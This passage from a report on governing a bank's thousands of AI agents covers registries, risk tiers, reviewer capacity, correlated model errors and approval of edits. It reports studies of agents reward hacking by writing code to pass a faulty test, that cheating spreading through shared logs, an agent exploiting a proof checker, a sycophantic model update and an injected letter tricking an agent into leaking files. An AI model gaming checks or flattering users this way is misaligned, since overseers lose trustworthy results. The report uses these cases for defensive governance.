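One academic paper does put numbers on the benefits. Acharya (2026), in *Governing the Agentic Enterprise*, sorts agent sprawl into five patterns:

- agents that duplicate each other's functions
- shadow agents, which the firm does not know about
- orphaned agents, which have no owner
- permission creep, in which an agent gains more access over time
- chains of agents that delegate work to one another unmonitored

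He then ranks firms on five levels by how well they govern agents in 12 areas. Firms on the top two levels had 94.3% less sprawl and 96.4% fewer risk incidents than those on the lowest, and completed 32.6% more tasks effectively.

These firms are simulated. The results come from 750 runs of a computer model covering five business scenarios and five levels of governance, or 30 runs per combination if divided evenly. The modeller decides how strongly a control such as a registry affects the number of incidents, and the output largely follows from that choice. The paper reports statistically significant differences between levels, but this rules out only chance variation between runs and doesn't show that real firms would see the same effect. The five patterns are a useful checklist for someone reading a registry, but the percentages are not forecasts and are not a sound basis for a bank's budget.

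*The CASE Framework* (2026) also objects that maturity models of this sort measure whether governance activities exist and how widely a firm has adopted them, but not whether they are the right ones. A bank could score well for having a registry that covers every department even if hundreds of agents were missing from it.

### Estimating what is missing

The example bank can estimate that number by scanning its logs for agents and checking what share of them are in its registry. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and see what share of it is marked.

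Suppose the registry holds 3,000 agents, a log scan finds 1,500, and 1,200 are in both. The registry then contains 80% of the agents in the scan (1,200 divided by 1,500). If it also contains 80% of all the bank's agents, the total is 3,000 / 0.8, or 3,750. The usual formula gives the same answer:

total ≈ registered × scanned / in both = 3,000 × 1,500 / 1,200 = 3,750

Together the two lists contain 3,300 different agents (3,000 + 1,500 − 1,200), which leaves about 450 that neither method found. The registry is missing about 750: those 450 and the 300 that only the scan found.

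The calculation assumes that registered agents are no more likely than unregistered ones to appear in the scan. In practice they often are, because an agent on the bank's approved platform is easy to register and easy to detect, while one on a private laptop is neither. The scan then over-represents agents the bank already knows about, so the registry looks more complete than it is and the estimate is too low.

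For example, suppose the bank really has 2,000 agents on the approved platform and 2,500 elsewhere. All 2,000 on the platform are registered, and the scan detects half of them. Of the 2,500 elsewhere, 40% are registered, and the scan detects 20% of both the registered and the unregistered agents.

| | Actual number | Registered | Found by scan | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved platform | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
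| Elsewhere | 2,500 | 1,000 | 500 | 200 |
| Whole bank | 4,500 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,200 |

The bottom row has the same registry, scan and overlap as before, so the bank would again estimate 3,750 agents. It actually has 4,500, of which 1,200 are in neither the registry nor the scan, well over twice the estimated 450. Chance is a smaller concern, because with lists this long it would rarely move the estimate by more than about 75. Estimating each group separately corrects the error. The approved platform gives 2,000 × 1,000 / 1,000 = 2,000 and the rest gives 1,000 × 500 / 200 = 2,500, for the true total of 4,500.

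Poor records can also make the estimate too high. If 100 agents have different names in the two lists and staff fail to match them, the overlap drops to 1,100 and the estimate rises to about 4,090. If 300 of the registered agents no longer exist, the bank should remove them before calculating the estimate, which would lower it to 3,375.

Calculations of this kind don't cover agents that could not have appeared in either list, such as one that an employee runs on her own phone and feeds by retyping customers' letters. The risk team has to ask staff about those. It could visit ten randomly chosen teams, list every agent they use and check how many are in the registry. Staff will answer more honestly if the bank promises to register any unregistered agent they disclose without reprimanding anyone.

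## Deciding which agents need central review

Once the example bank has a reasonably complete registry, its 12 specialists must decide which of the 3,000 agents to examine themselves. One way is to sort the agents into risk tiers, which determine how much checking each agent gets. An agent in the top tier might need a specialist's full review before launch and several more each year, while one in the bottom tier can go live as soon as it is registered.

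### Properties that set the tier

An agent's tier should reflect the harm it could do. That depends mainly on what the agent can change, whether the bank can undo the change, whose data the agent reads, whom it affects and how much it decides alone. IMDA, the Singapore government agency for digital technology and media, includes scope of action, reversibility and autonomy in its framework for AI agents. A summary of the framework's June 2026 version by the software vendor LatticeFlow AI (2026) also lists other factors, including access to sensitive data and external systems.

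An agent's permissions determine what it can change, regardless of its instructions. Suppose the builder instructs the refund agent never to pay more than £50, but the refund system would accept a £5,000 payment from it. The bank should rate it as an agent that can pay £5,000, because the model may not follow the instruction and the builder can delete it in seconds. If the refund system itself rejects anything over £50, the bank can take that cap into account when it sets the agent's tier.

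Whether the bank can undo a change depends partly on how soon someone notices it. A clerk can correct a customer's address in a minute, but if an agent enters the wrong address on Monday and the bank posts a new card there on Tuesday, a correction on Friday comes too late. Nobody can undo a disclosure, so an agent that only reads data may still belong in a high tier. The danger is greatest when an agent with access to confidential files also reads text from outsiders and can send messages, because a hostile letter might trick it into sending the files to a stranger.

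The people an agent affects also differ in how well they can protect themselves. A team of six will probably notice and complain if its scheduling agent fails, but a customer who is wrongly refused may never learn that the bank made a mistake.

If each of these properties is scored from 1 to 3 and the scores are added up, a severely dangerous agent can get the same total as a much less dangerous one. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices without approval might score 3 for what it can change, 3 for reversibility, 3 for autonomy, 1 for data and 1 for the people it affects, for a total of 11. An agent that drafts loan offers for a clerk to check might score 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 on the same properties, which also adds up to 11. Yet the invoice agent could lose a great deal of the bank's money overnight, while the loan agent's drafts have no effect until the clerk acts.

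It is safer to name a few conditions, any one of which sends an agent to the central team. The example bank might choose three: the agent moves money or changes a customer's record without a person's approval, it sends anything outside the bank without approval, or its output feeds a decision about a customer. Applied to four of the bank's agents, the conditions give these results:

| Agent | What it can change | Can the bank undo it? | Whose data it reads | Whom it affects | What it decides alone | Checking |
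|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting notes (current accounts) | A draft task list | Yes | One team's | That team | The wording | Short check |
| Income estimate (home loans) | Nothing directly | Yes, until the bank refuses the loan | Applicants' | Applicants | The estimate, but not the loan | Full review |
| Refunds (cards) | Card accounts, by up to £50 a time | Usually, if somebody notices | Card customers' | Card customers | Whether to pay | Full review |
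| Address lookup (current accounts) | Nothing | Not once a letter has gone to the wrong person | All customers' | Customers of every product line | Which address to return | Full review |

The address agent is hard to rate because it changes nothing and meets none of the three conditions by itself, but the refund agent posts letters to whatever address the address agent returns. The bank should rate an agent that supplies facts to other agents by what those agents do with the facts.

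### How the MindForge handbook rates materiality

Banks in Singapore have a more official method. On 20 March 2026 the regulator, MAS, announced a toolkit from Project MindForge, an industry initiative it leads (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector*, 2026). The main part of the toolkit is a 173-page operational handbook. A consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms developed it, according to Digital Policy Alert. Participants included DBS, OCBC, Standard Chartered and BlackRock (Singapore Law Watch, *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions*), and Accenture, AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft were technology and consulting partners (Rajah & Tann, *MAS Project MindForge*). The handbook therefore draws on practical experience, but its contributors include firms that MAS supervises and firms that sell them AI.

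The method rates each use case, meaning each job that a firm gives to AI. Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* summarises the handbook's shorter version for executives. It says that firms should assess the materiality of each use case, apply controls in proportion, and review the use case before and after deployment. IBM, which sells AI governance products, also recommends governing by use case, arguing that risk depends on context. The same language model may power one agent that writes meeting notes and another that pays refunds, so rating only the model would put both agents in one tier.

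The handbook supports MAS's guidelines on AI risk. The November 2025 draft of those guidelines named three factors for rating materiality, which Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* sets out:

- Impact is what a failure could do to the firm, its customers and others.
- Complexity depends on the AI technology, its application and the data it uses.
- Reliance is how much autonomy the system has and how much human oversight there is in the process it supports.

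A home-loans agent that estimates incomes rates high on impact, because a wrong figure could make a family lose a house. It rates low on reliance as long as an underwriter checks the payslips. The refund agent rates low on impact, because each mistake costs at most £50, but high on reliance, because no person approves the payment.

Impact covers three of the five properties: what the agent can change, whether the bank can undo it, and whom it affects. Reliance covers how much the agent decides alone. Complexity is less helpful for sorting agents because it separates language models from simple scorecards, and every agent in the registry runs on a language model. A bank could make this factor more useful by counting an agent's tools and checking whether the agent reads text written by outsiders.

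The draft based the depth of testing, explanation and vendor checks on an agent's rating, so a bank that rates an agent too low weakens all three.

### How AWS separates self-service from council approval

AWS's *Managing AI agent sprawl across business units* proposes a simpler dividing line. AWS sells platforms for building and running agents, so it benefits when firms approve more agents faster. Under its scheme, a central council must approve some agents before launch. Others are self-service, so the platform registers them automatically and the business unit deploys them without council review. Self-service agents still need a documented owner and measurable usage.

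An agent needs central governance if it can modify data outside its own business unit, or if its failure could affect another unit or anyone outside the firm. Otherwise it can be self-service. AWS then divides agents into four tiers:

- Tier 1 is for safety-critical and customer-facing agents. They need full central governance, formal certification, continuous monitoring and a person involved in consequential actions.
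- Tier 2 is for agents that work across units or on shared data. They must meet central standards, and someone must review their access to other units' data.
- Tier 3 is for agents that stay inside one unit. The unit governs them within central limits, and the centre reviews them periodically.
- Tier 4 is for personal assistants that summarise or draft. They cannot write to shared systems.

The boundary test is easy to apply because it depends mostly on which systems an agent can reach, but it doesn't account for whether the firm can undo a mistake. An agent in home loans that deletes duplicate files from that unit's own archive touches no other unit, so the head of home loans could treat it as self-service, even though it might permanently delete the only copy of a contract. AWS partly corrects for this in a note that bases the governance an agent needs on "blast radius x degree of autonomy",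 where blast radius is how far the effects of a failure would reach. By this formula, a highly autonomous agent inside one unit may need more governance than a closely supervised one that crosses units.

AWS expects most firms to relax central control as their units gain experience, though it accepts that firms under strict financial rules may keep it permanently. The signs it suggests that a firm is ready include two quarters without a critical incident and a registration rate above 90%. The example bank would fail the registration test, since only 80% of its agents were registered even by the optimistic estimate from its log scan.

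### What 12 reviewers can check

Suppose a full review takes 20 hours, which is enough to read the agent's instructions and permissions, run it on old cases, mark the results and question the owner. The 12 specialists have 19,200 hours a year (12 × 1,600), and reviewing all 3,000 agents once would take 60,000 hours. They would need more than three years, during which staff would change or discard many of the agents.

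If the team instead reviews only the 150 riskiest agents, it can do so at launch and four times a year, and give each of the others a one-hour check:

| Work | Calculation | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Full reviews of the top tier | 150 agents × 5 reviews × 20 hours | 15,000 |
| Short checks of the rest | 2,850 agents × 1 hour | 2,850 |
| Total | | 17,850 |
| Left over | 19,200 − 17,850 | 1,350 |

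An hour is enough for a specialist to confirm that the owner still works at the bank, that the stated purpose makes sense and that the permissions fit the tier, but not to establish how often the agent is wrong.

The plan has little slack. Each agent that moves into the top tier takes 100 hours a year instead of one, so the team could handle at most 163 top-tier agents if it used every spare hour, and fewer once it also reviewed agents after edits. AWS's first tier would be far too large for this team because a retail bank has so many customer-facing agents. If a third of the registry were customer-facing, full reviews of those 1,000 agents would take 100,000 hours.

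The top tier should include every agent that could do serious harm, even if there are more than the 150 the team has time to review. If the bank's conditions put 400 agents in the top tier, the plan needs 42,600 hours, or 27 people. The bank can hire more reviewers, review each agent less often, or reduce the number of agents that meet the conditions. The last option is often the cheapest, because an agent may no longer need a full review if its builder removes its permission to send emails without approval.

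### The argument for tiers

The team should spend most of its time on 5% of the agents only if the possible harm is concentrated in a small share of them. The shortage of hours doesn't establish this, only that the team must leave something out. There is indirect evidence that harm is concentrated, because most agents at large firms are little used. BBVA's staff, for example, frequently use about a fifth of the custom GPTs they have made. But use is a poor measure of possible harm. An agent that runs once a year to calculate customers' tax statements may be able to do more harm than one that hundreds of people use to tidy their notes.

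The bank must also be able to identify the dangerous agents without reviewing every agent; otherwise, sorting them would take as long as the reviews it was meant to replace. The registry helps because looking up an agent's permissions, data and links is much quicker than testing its behaviour.

A full review of a risky agent is then worthwhile only if it achieves more than the same hours would elsewhere. This is plausible for the review at launch, which may reveal that the agent can pay the wrong people, but less certain for the fourth repeat review of an agent that has hardly changed. If the team did two repeat reviews a year instead of four, it could cover about 100 more agents in the same hours.

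Finally, the combined harm from all the agents that get only a short check must stay tolerable. The bank can't establish this from tiers, because a tier describes only one agent.

The first two conditions are reasonable for most banks if agents are rated honestly. The weak points are who supplies the ratings and what happens when many low-tier agents fail together.

### When builders rate their own agents

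BCG's *AI Risk Management Needs a Better Model* (2026) recommends that the team proposing an AI use answer a short series of questions, each tied to a possible risk. A system would then route the proposal by risk and novelty. BCG, which sells advice on such programmes, says the answers together give an accurate measure of the inherent risk, which is the risk before any controls.

How well a questionnaire identifies the agents that need central review depends on who answers it, and the person who answers has the most to gain from a low risk tier. A clerk who wants her agent live by Friday has a reason to call its effect on customers "minor", and she may sincerely believe it. She knows how she intends to use the agent but may not know that its connection to the customer database also lets it edit records.

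Software can compute an agent's risk tier from its actual permissions. An agent whose account can write to the payment system goes in the top tier, whatever its builder says about it. The software can repeat the calculation every night, so an agent that gains a new connection moves up without anyone reporting it.

This removes much of the problem, but software can't work out an agent's purpose from its permissions. Two agents may have the same read-only access to payslips, one to estimate an applicant's income and the other to count how many payslips arrived. Computed tiers can also be too high because many agents run with their creator's access. A manager's meeting-notes agent, for example, may appear able to approve loans. If hundreds of harmless agents are put in the top tier this way, reviewers will start to approve them without proper checks.

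A sensible rule is to use the higher of the computed tier and the builder's own rating. The builder can then raise the tier by answering honestly, but can lower it only by giving up some of the agent's permissions or persuading a specialist. The bank should also calculate a tier for each chain of linked agents. Otherwise a builder could split a risky agent into one that reads confidential files and one that sends emails, and neither would look dangerous alone.

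The team can measure how well the rule works by fully reviewing a random sample of low-tier agents. If four out of 100 belonged in the top tier, about 114 of the 2,850 low-tier agents probably would too. Fully reviewing those would take about 11,300 more hours a year, more than half of the team's total.

### When low-risk agents fail together

Even if every agent is rated correctly, the 2,850 minor agents could together do serious harm. How serious depends on whether their faults are independent. Suppose that each of the bank's 3,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of a fault on any given day. If the faults have separate causes, the bank will see an average of three a day (3,000 × 0.001), and ten or more in a day about once every two and a half years. If each fault takes half an hour to fix, the bank will need an average of an hour and a half of staff time a day.

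Suppose instead that all the faults have one cause, such as a language model that every agent uses. Each agent still has a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day, and the average is still three faults a day. But on 999 days out of 1,000 no agent fails, and on the remaining day all 3,000 fail at once. Fixing them would take 1,500 hours, nearly a year's work for one person, while customers waited.

Reviewing any single agent would show a fault rate of 0.1% in both cases. More careful reviews of individual agents would not reveal the difference, because it lies in what the agents have in common. Real agents fall between the two cases. If shared causes accounted for a tenth of each agent's fault rate, the bank would still face a day of total failure about once in 27 years.

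Running the agents on several vendors' models may not solve the problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On the first, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33%. On the second, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, such pairs agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

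Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, tended to agree more. More accurate models also tended to agree more, even when they came from different companies. A bank that buys the two most accurate models on the market may therefore get less variety than it expects.

A more recent paper, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found even closer agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but wrong answers won the vote too often.

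Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, around 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% (0.75 to the power of 20) if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of that overlap is legitimate, because a weak applicant should rank low everywhere. But a bank's customer could similarly be turned down for a card, a current account and a home loan because the agents for all three misread the same unusual payslip.

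Using one model to check another has the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade other models' answers, it overrated less accurate models because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own.

These results come mostly from exam questions, and they measure which wrong answer two models choose, not how often both are wrong. They have little bearing on outages or faulty updates, which a second vendor protects against better than it does against wrong answers. If the bank splits its agents evenly between two models, and each model has an independent 0.1% chance of an outage each day, half the agents will fail about once in 500 days, but all of them will fail together only about once in a million days.

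### When one agent's cheating spreads

Agents can also acquire a fault from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, which means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it took part in. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told the agent to stop and report if it could not complete the task. The study counted an agent as cheating if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test.

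In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's code from the previous round and labelled it "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents whose file contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose file contained only honest work. No one had planted these cheats. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of agents cheated, which Vaid traced to a sentence telling them that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted.

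Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file also cheated. In another, adding a line to the file that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. These comparisons are the study's strongest evidence because Vaid kept the code the same and changed only the file's description of it.

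He also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest cheated 2% of the time. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%.

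Some results are more reassuring. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The choice of model also mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. The percentages don't transfer to a bank, because every task was programming, most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat.

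The mechanism might, however. In a separate case study, Google DeepMind researchers put 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a hole in the software that checked the proofs, and fake solutions to the remaining problems spread through a shared library in 27 minutes, according to the technology site tbreak. Nobody had told the agents to look for the hole.

Suppose several agents at the example bank close routine enquiries and share a log of closed cases. The system counts a case as resolved if the customer doesn't write again within a day. One agent starts sending replies so confusing that customers give up, and the log marks its cases as resolved. Other agents that consult the log for examples may copy the replies. Each agent handles only minor enquiries, so a reviewer might put all of them in a low tier. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson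 concludes from three recent cases that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups.

### Limits on the population as a whole

Sorting agents into tiers doesn't reveal faults they share, so the bank also needs limits that apply to many agents together. The simplest limit is a ceiling on their combined actions. A cap of £50 per refund still allows a loss of £50,000 if an agent makes 1,000 wrong payments, or if 100 copies make ten each. A daily ceiling of £5,000 on all refunds by agents would limit losses from wrong refunds to that amount a day. The bank could set similar ceilings on messages to customers and changes to their records.

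The bank should also limit how many agents change at once. When a vendor releases a new version of its language model, the bank can move 30 agents to it first, then 300, then the rest. A fault that appears on the first day then affects only 1% of the agents. This works only if the bank's contract lets it keep the old version for a while, and a staged rollout doesn't help with a fault that takes months to show.

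A component that many agents depend on belongs in the top tier, even if every agent that uses it is minor. The bank's 3,000 agents might share two language models, 15 common tools and 20 popular templates. Full reviews of all 37 would take 740 of the 1,350 hours the team has left. Reviewing a template that 400 agents copied probably does more good per hour than reviewing any one of the copies.

Records that agents learn from need their own limits. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see, and circulating an honest agent's warning before the system accepts the work. The timing matters because, after a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the file already marked as accepted. The bank could also restrict which agents may read a shared log, so that a bad example in cards doesn't reach agents in home loans.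 That would make good work harder to reuse, so it makes most sense where the system's measure of success is easy to cheat.

The right ceiling depends on how much damage the bank can repair. If its staff can correct 200 wrong customer records in a day, the bank might let agents change a few thousand records a day while their error rate stays low. It should stop them all once checks suggest that more than 200 of the day's changes are wrong. A ceiling set this way will sometimes stop agents that are working properly. For example, if a shop's payment terminal double-charges thousands of customers, agents could reach their ceiling by issuing genuine refunds. The bank then needs someone with the authority to raise the ceiling that same day.

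## When a changed agent needs approval again

A material change is an edit to an agent, or to something the agent depends on, that requires fresh approval. When the example bank's risk team approves the refund agent, it relies on what it knows of the agent's purpose, permissions, users and error rate in tests. A change is material if it could make any of that untrue, however short the edit. Correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's greeting is not material, but raising its refund cap from £50 to £500 is, because it changes what the agent is permitted to do.

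### Changes by the builder and changes elsewhere

| What changes | Example for the refund agent | Who changes it | Does the agent's edit history show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Refund double charges" becomes "refund disputed charges" | Builder | Yes |
| Data | The builder attaches a new refund policy | Builder | Yes |
| Tools | The builder adds a tool that closes card accounts | Builder | Yes |
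| Audience | The builder shares the agent with branch staff | Builder | Yes |
| Model | A new version replaces the language model | Vendor | No |
| Data source | Payment records start to list pending charges separately | Another department | No |
| Linked agent | A colleague edits the address agent | Another builder | No |

The last three changes do not affect the refund agent's own settings. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) warns that new model versions and updated document collections can alter a product's behaviour without any visible change to its code, and that a regulated firm may then have to reassess it. The DPO Centre, a data protection consultancy, says that successive updates can gradually expand what an agent does. It advises firms to review material updates before they go live, which means a bank has to identify which updates are material.

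### Why one approval does not last

If staff at the example bank edited every agent monthly, they would make 36,000 edits a year. At 20 hours per full review, reviewing every edit would take 720,000 hours a year and require 450 reviewers, but the bank has 12. If the team reviews each agent only at launch, its approvals soon no longer match the agents in use. Reviewing agents only when staff edit them would also miss cases where a vendor changes the underlying model.

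*Agent Risk Management*, an essay on governing agents in large firms, treats approval before launch as the start of "controlled exposure". It recommends a shift "from certification to convergence", in which a firm keeps bringing an agent back within acceptable limits as it changes, instead of trying to prove once that the agent is safe.

### How far small changes shift behaviour

Some small edits to an agent have large effects, although ignoring small edits could save a bank most of the work of reapproval. *Insights Generator* (2026) describes an agent whose instructions were changed by adding one sentence, which told it to write its best estimate when unsure of a value instead of leaving the value out. The agent's score fell from 0.80 to 0.58, and in 12 of the 13 tasks that it newly failed, it had filled in a cell that should have stayed empty. A human reviewer might well have approved the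 added sentence because it reads like sensible advice.

Professional teams also miss such effects. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that in April 2026 the company added a line to its programming agent's instructions to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal tests showed no decline. After release, the company ran a broader set of tests, found a 3% drop on one of them, and removed the line four days after shipping it. Two other changes had also made the product worse that spring. Because the changes affected different users at different times, the company at first found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

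In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered one input at a time, such as the user's request, a procedure document or a tool's description. They removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or inserted something false. Ten models lost an average of 21.8% of their score on one set of 25 tasks and 26.4% on another. Because the researchers chose alterations meant to cause trouble, these figures show how badly agents can react to a faulty edit rather than the effect of a typical edit.

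The size of a change was a poor guide to its effect. For one model, a false description of a tool lowered task success by 21.1 percentage points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3 and adding a fake one by 4.3. Each group had only about 20 cases, so the difference is roughly four lost tasks versus one. A plausible reason is that a missing tool produces an error message and a false description does not. In 27 of 30 failures that Xu and colleagues examined, the agent never said that anything might be wrong, so a bank can't rely on its agents to report a bad edit.

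New models cause similar problems. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran 25 programming prompts three to five times each on seven versions of Claude. Database and login code stayed stable from one version to the next, but output that had to follow a strict format often changed. One model's database code passed every test one day and failed one test the next. The researchers took this as a sign that the vendor had changed something without announcing it, but with so few runs, chance could also explain it.

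### How far to trust a repeated test

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much agents' test scores vary by chance. They ran 12 combinations of model, software and settings ten times each on 500 programming tasks, for 60,000 runs in total. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even though nothing changed between its ten runs. Turning the model's randomness setting to zero did not remove the variation.

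According to the study's calculations, at a typical level of variation, a tester needs about nine full runs of each version to detect a two-point change reliably, and 36 to detect a one-point change. A bank that tests an agent once before an edit and once after it can't tell a two-point decline from chance variation. The agents in the study solved well under 70% of their tasks. The score of an agent that is right 99% of the time has less room to vary, so testing it may take fewer runs.

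Scores on single tasks can vary far more between runs than average scores do. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports that one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure of this inconsistency. They run each task several times, find the share of successes *p*, and compute

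consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 for consistency, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. If the refund agent handles a certain dispute correctly four times out of five, its consistency score is 0.36, although it would probably pass a single test. Consistency was low across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and many were still sensitive to a rewording of the same instructions.

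### A release process for edits

The example bank can let most edits through without a reviewer if software checks every edit and a person reviews only the ones it flags.

The builder edits a draft while the approved version continues to run. When she submits the draft, the platform saves a copy of everything that affects the agent's behaviour, including its instructions, files, tool descriptions, model version and the versions of any linked agents. If the platform saved only the instructions, the bank could restore the old wording and still get different behaviour.

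Software then compares the agent's permissions before and after the edit, including anything the agent can reach through other agents. This comparison is exact because permissions are a list. Reworded instructions also need tests, because software is much less reliable at interpreting their meaning.

The platform tests a changed agent by rerunning a fixed set of cases, such as the refund agent's 300 old disputes. Chishti and colleagues recommend setting a minimum result for each kind of risk in advance and blocking any version that misses one, so that an improvement in one area can't hide a decline in another. They admit that they chose their thresholds by intuition, and that nobody yet knows how to tell whether a set of test cases covers enough.

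*RADE* (2026) adds a simple measure of how much two versions differ:

drift = cases in which the two versions choose different outcomes / all cases

If the old and new refund agents disagree in 12 of 300 disputes on whether to pay, refuse or ask a clerk, the drift is 4%. The new version may be right in all 12, so drift doesn't show whether the agent got worse, but the comparison identifies which disputes a reviewer should read. It misses changes within an outcome, such as paying £45 where the old version paid £40, so the bank has to check the amounts as well. The bank should also run the old version twice on the same disputes. If those two runs disagree in ten disputes, the 12 disagreements between versions are no sign that the edit had any effect.

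*RADE* recommends testing on fresh cases alongside the fixed set, which also makes it harder for builders to tune an agent to answers they know. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) suggests replaying an action after the facts or the rules have changed. For instance, an agent that correctly paid a refund last month should refuse the same claim today because the bank has already paid it.

An edit that passes goes to a few users first, perhaps two of the 40 clerks for a week. At 20,000 disputes a year, those two would handle about 19 that week. If the new version mishandled one dispute in 100, the trial would have about a 17% chance of including a mishandled one (1 − 0.99¹⁹). A short trial can catch gross failures and limit their harm, but detecting a subtle decline takes a longer one. After its trouble in April, Anthropic said it would add waiting periods and gradual releases for changes that might make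 its product less capable.

If a changed agent goes wrong, the bank rolls back to the previous version, but this doesn't recover money or letters already sent. Reid and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints during long tasks so that staff can also restore the agent's state, which matters if the faulty version has written false notes into its memory. The language model that the previous version used may also no longer be available. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release.

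Finally, every approval expires, perhaps after a year for minor agents and three months for the riskiest. If nobody renews it, the agent loses its permission to change anything. Expiry prompts a review of agents that no edit has flagged, such as one that users have quietly started using for a new purpose. This need not add work, because the team already plans an hour a year for each minor agent and a full review every quarter for each of the 150 riskiest. The bank should spread out the expiry dates. Renewing 3,000 approvals over 250 working days means 12 a day, but if they all expired in January, reviewers would approve most of them with little scrutiny.

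### Edits that a person should always see

Some edits should go to a person even if the new version passes every test:

- a new permission to pay, delete, change records or send messages outside the bank, or a higher limit on any of these
- access to a new kind of personal or confidential data
- the removal of a step at which a person approves the agent's work
- a new group of users
- a new purpose, or a new rule about whom the agent refuses
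- a change to the test cases or their expected answers

The last item is there because a builder whose edit fails a test could otherwise make it pass by changing the answer.

After its planned reviews of agents and shared components, the central team has about 610 hours a year left. At an hour per edit, that covers 1.7% of the 36,000 edits, so local leads in the business units would have to review most of the flagged edits to minor agents. If staff edited the 150 riskiest agents monthly, reviewing those edits would take about three times the hours available. The bank could instead let builders release new versions of those agents only once a quarter, just before the full review already due, and keep the spare hours for urgent fixes. When several edits go out together, though, it is harder to find the one that caused a fault. Anthropic deals with this by removing lines from its instructions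 one at a time and rerunning the tests.

### Four hard cases

Rewording one sentence of an agent's instructions can be a material change. Suppose a builder changes "refund the customer if the records show two charges" to "refund the customer if the letter and the records clearly show two charges", and 20 of the 300 test disputes come from customers who write little English. The agent used to get 19 of those 20 right and now gets 11, because it treats their letters as unclear. Overall accuracy drops by only 2.7 percentage points, which could pass for chance in a single run, but accuracy for this group drops by 40. The edit is material because it changes who is refused. To catch it, the bank has to score each group of customers separately and repeat the tests for small groups several times.

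**A new tool under an unchanged prompt.** The home-loans agent that estimates incomes gains an email tool. Its prompt is unchanged, and it passes all its old tests because none of them involves sending email. But it can now send applicants' payslips to strangers, so the change is material whatever the tests show. The comparison of permissions catches this change, but it would miss a rewritten description of a tool the agent already had, the kind of change that did the most damage in the *AgentPerturb* comparison. The platform should therefore treat a changed tool description as an edit to every agent that uses the tool, and rerun those agents' tests.

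Small edits can add up to a large change without triggering a review. Suppose the bank sends an edit to a reviewer if it changes the outcome in more than 2% of cases, and a builder makes 12 edits in a year that each change 1%. If the edits affect different cases, the agent ends the year deciding 12% of cases differently. The bank can prevent this by comparing each new version with the last one a person approved, instead of with the previous version. The third edit would then trigger a review. This also stops builders from avoiding a review by splitting one large edit into several small ones.

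**A vendor's update can reach every agent overnight.** On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more eager to please, to the point of validating users' doubts and encouraging impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. A refund agent that became more eager to please might start accepting weak claims. Vendors can also change a service by accident. Chishti and colleagues cite faults in August 2025 that misrouted up to 16% of requests to one Claude model, although customers could see no change in how they connected to it.

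The best protection is a contract that fixes the model version, so that the bank can choose when to adopt a new one and do so in stages. *AI Assurance* recommends treating each change of version as a separate release, because a new model may interpret the same instructions differently. With 50 test cases per agent and three runs of each, retesting all 3,000 agents takes 450,000 runs, so software has to mark them and people read only the results that changed. If the vendor won't fix the version, the bank can run a few test cases every morning and suspend payments by agents when the results shift. This limits the harm to about a day but doesn't prevent it.

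### Agents whose tasks nobody can list

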